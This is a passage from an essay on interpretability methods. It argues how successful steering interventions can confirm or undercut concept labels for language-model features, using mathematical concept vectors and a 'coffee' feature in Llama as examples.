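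Steering with these vectors had little effect. In the 7-billion-parameter model, Gangloff took texts about a narrow concept and added the vector for a broader one that includes it. The broader concept's name then appeared at most 0.73 times per 100 words, up from 0.51, and a judge model didn't rate the texts as being more about that concept. On questions such as "How many seconds are in a week?", the name of the added concept hardly ever appeared. Stronger steering made the text incoherent.

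Gangloff explains this by comparing each concept vector with a "writing vector", the direction that most increases the model's score for the concept's name. For mathematical concepts, the median cosine between the two vectors was 0.02 in the smaller model and 0.01 in the larger one. For emotions, whose vectors steer models well in other research, the averages were 0.06 and 0.09. Most mathematical names consist of several tokens, so Gangloff used the writing vector for the first token, but the gap remained when the comparison included only single-token names.

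A steering test that counts how often a concept's name appears in the output therefore partly measures how closely the vector aligns with a word. A vector can pass because it promotes the word, as with "Imagine" in the analogy vector. It can also fail because it doesn't promote the word, even if it tracks the concept well.

A mathematical label such as "abelian group" can be checked without steering, by comparing texts about groups that fit the label with texts about groups that don't. A group is a set of things that can be combined according to certain rules, and it is abelian if the order of combination doesn't matter. The integers under addition are abelian, but the group $S_3$ is not. Yet texts about $S_3$ scored higher along the "abelian group" vector than texts about the integers.

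The vectors failed more general tests of this kind too. Every abelian group is a group, so a text about abelian groups should score higher for "group" than for an unrelated concept at the same distance in Gangloff's network of definitions. Across all such comparisons, the vectors did about as well as guessing. They reflected how closely related two concepts were, but simple word statistics did so just as well.

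The models contained the information that the vector lacked. A probe trained to judge statements such as "$S_3$ is an abelian group" separated true statements from difficult false ones with an AUROC of about 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.98 in the larger one. "Abelian group" was therefore too specific a label for the vector, which mostly tracked the subject area. Few concepts outside mathematics have definitions exact enough for such a check.

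### Hypotheses, control and varied tests

According to Ronge and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers who verified labels by steering also recommended treating automatic labels as hypotheses. This is one good defence of steering, since a wrong label then doesn't discredit the method. But a test does little to support a label if the label's main rival would also pass it, and readers who see "references to coffee" beside a feature may not know how the label was tested. Freiesleben warns that some tools already explain models to their users on the assumption that individual units represent human concepts.

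A feature may also be useful for controlling a model even if its label is wrong. Ronge and colleagues suggest asking less about what a feature represents and more about what changing it does and how reliably. They compare this to medicine, where regulators approve drugs based on trials without knowing every mechanism. Their argument is convincing when researchers have tested a steering vector on the kind of text where people will use it. If it produces good analogies there, its users may not care how much of the effect comes from the word "Imagine".

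The comparison with medicine is weaker when a model can receive any text. Nobody can test every prompt, so people use the label to decide where side effects are likely. Someone who wants a model to stop discussing coffee and trusts the label "coffee" has no reason to check how the intervention affects funeral notices. A more accurate label, such as "the token coff", would give them a reason, because "coffin" can begin with the same token.

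The strongest argument for treating successful interventions as support for a label is that evidence accumulates across varied tests. Suppose three tests each give a result that is twice as likely if the feature tracks the concept of coffee as if it tracks the letters "coff". If the odds start at 4:1 in favour of the concept, they rise to $4\times2\times2\times2$, or 32:1, which is a probability of about 97%, even though no single test is decisive. This calculation assumes that the results are independent given each hypothesis. Three English prompts about breakfast may succeed for the same reason, so together they could count for little more than one.

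Successful interventions can therefore confirm a label, provided that some of them would probably have failed if a rival label were correct.

### A test set for "coffee"

A researcher can choose such tests by writing down what each rival label predicts. For a feature labelled "coffee", the main rivals are the word "coffee", whatever it means in context, and the letters "coff". The table shows which items the feature should affect under each rival label.

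| Item | Why include it | Concept of coffee | Word "coffee" | Letters "coff" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "coffin" | same string, different sense | no | no | yes |
| "coffee table" | same word, different sense | weakly | yes | yes |
| "java", in a café | synonym | yes | no | no |
| German "Kaffee" | translation | yes | no | no |
| Russian "кофе" | other script | yes | no | no |
| "koffee" | respelling | yes | probably | no |

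Each item needs two tests. In the first, the researcher measures how active the feature is on the item in a natural sentence. In the second, they find prompts that the model would normally continue with the item, suppress the feature, and measure how far the item's probability falls. They repeat the second test with random directions of the same size, to see how far the probability would have fallen anyway, and with several coefficients, to see whether the result depends on the strength of the intervention.

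Some items are harder to interpret than they look. "Kaffee" ends in the same four letters as "coffee", and the Russian word sounds like the English one, as do the words for coffee in many languages. The Amharic word "buna" avoids both problems, but a small model may not have learned it, so a failure would mean little unless the model can translate the word. The result for "Koffee" depends on whether the model recognizes the misspelling as well as on what the feature tracks. If the feature is suspected of tracking a token rather than a string of letters, the set should also include both "coffeeshop" and "coffee", since only the first contains the token "coff" in Llama.

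Llama's better coffee feature, number 9463 in layer 18, has passed some of these tests. It responds to German and Japanese texts, which is strong evidence that it isn't detecting the letters "coff". Ronge and colleagues also gave the model a sentence about a part of a Swedish breakfast that comes mainly from Brazil. Without steering, the model continued with "100% Arabica coffee", and with the feature turned down it wrote "100% natural". The loss of "Arabica", which doesn't contain "coff", suggests that the feature represents the concept, but this is only one sample, with no comparison to steering along a random direction.

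Real features will often give mixed results, many of them informative. Suppose that suppressing a feature makes both "Kaffee" and "coffin" much less likely. A direction that carries both the concept and the string explains this better than either alone. Suppose the researcher initially gave the concept a probability of 60%, the string 15% and a mixture of the two 25%. Under these three readings, in that order, the fall in "Kaffee" has a probability of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.8, and the fall in "coffin" 0.05, 0.9 and 0.9. If the two results are independent given each reading, the mixture rises to 83%, while the concept falls to 11% and the string to 6%. The feature is then probably entangled, and the next step is to compare the size of the effect on "coffin" with that on "Kaffee".

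Other mixed results call for narrower labels. If the feature is active on every coffee item but suppressing it changes nothing, "coffee" may describe what activates the feature but not its effect. If suppressing it affects "coffee" and "java" but not the words for coffee in other languages, the direction may promote a group of English words, or the model may represent coffee separately in each language. A label that holds at a coefficient of −2 but fails at −20 should be given with that range.
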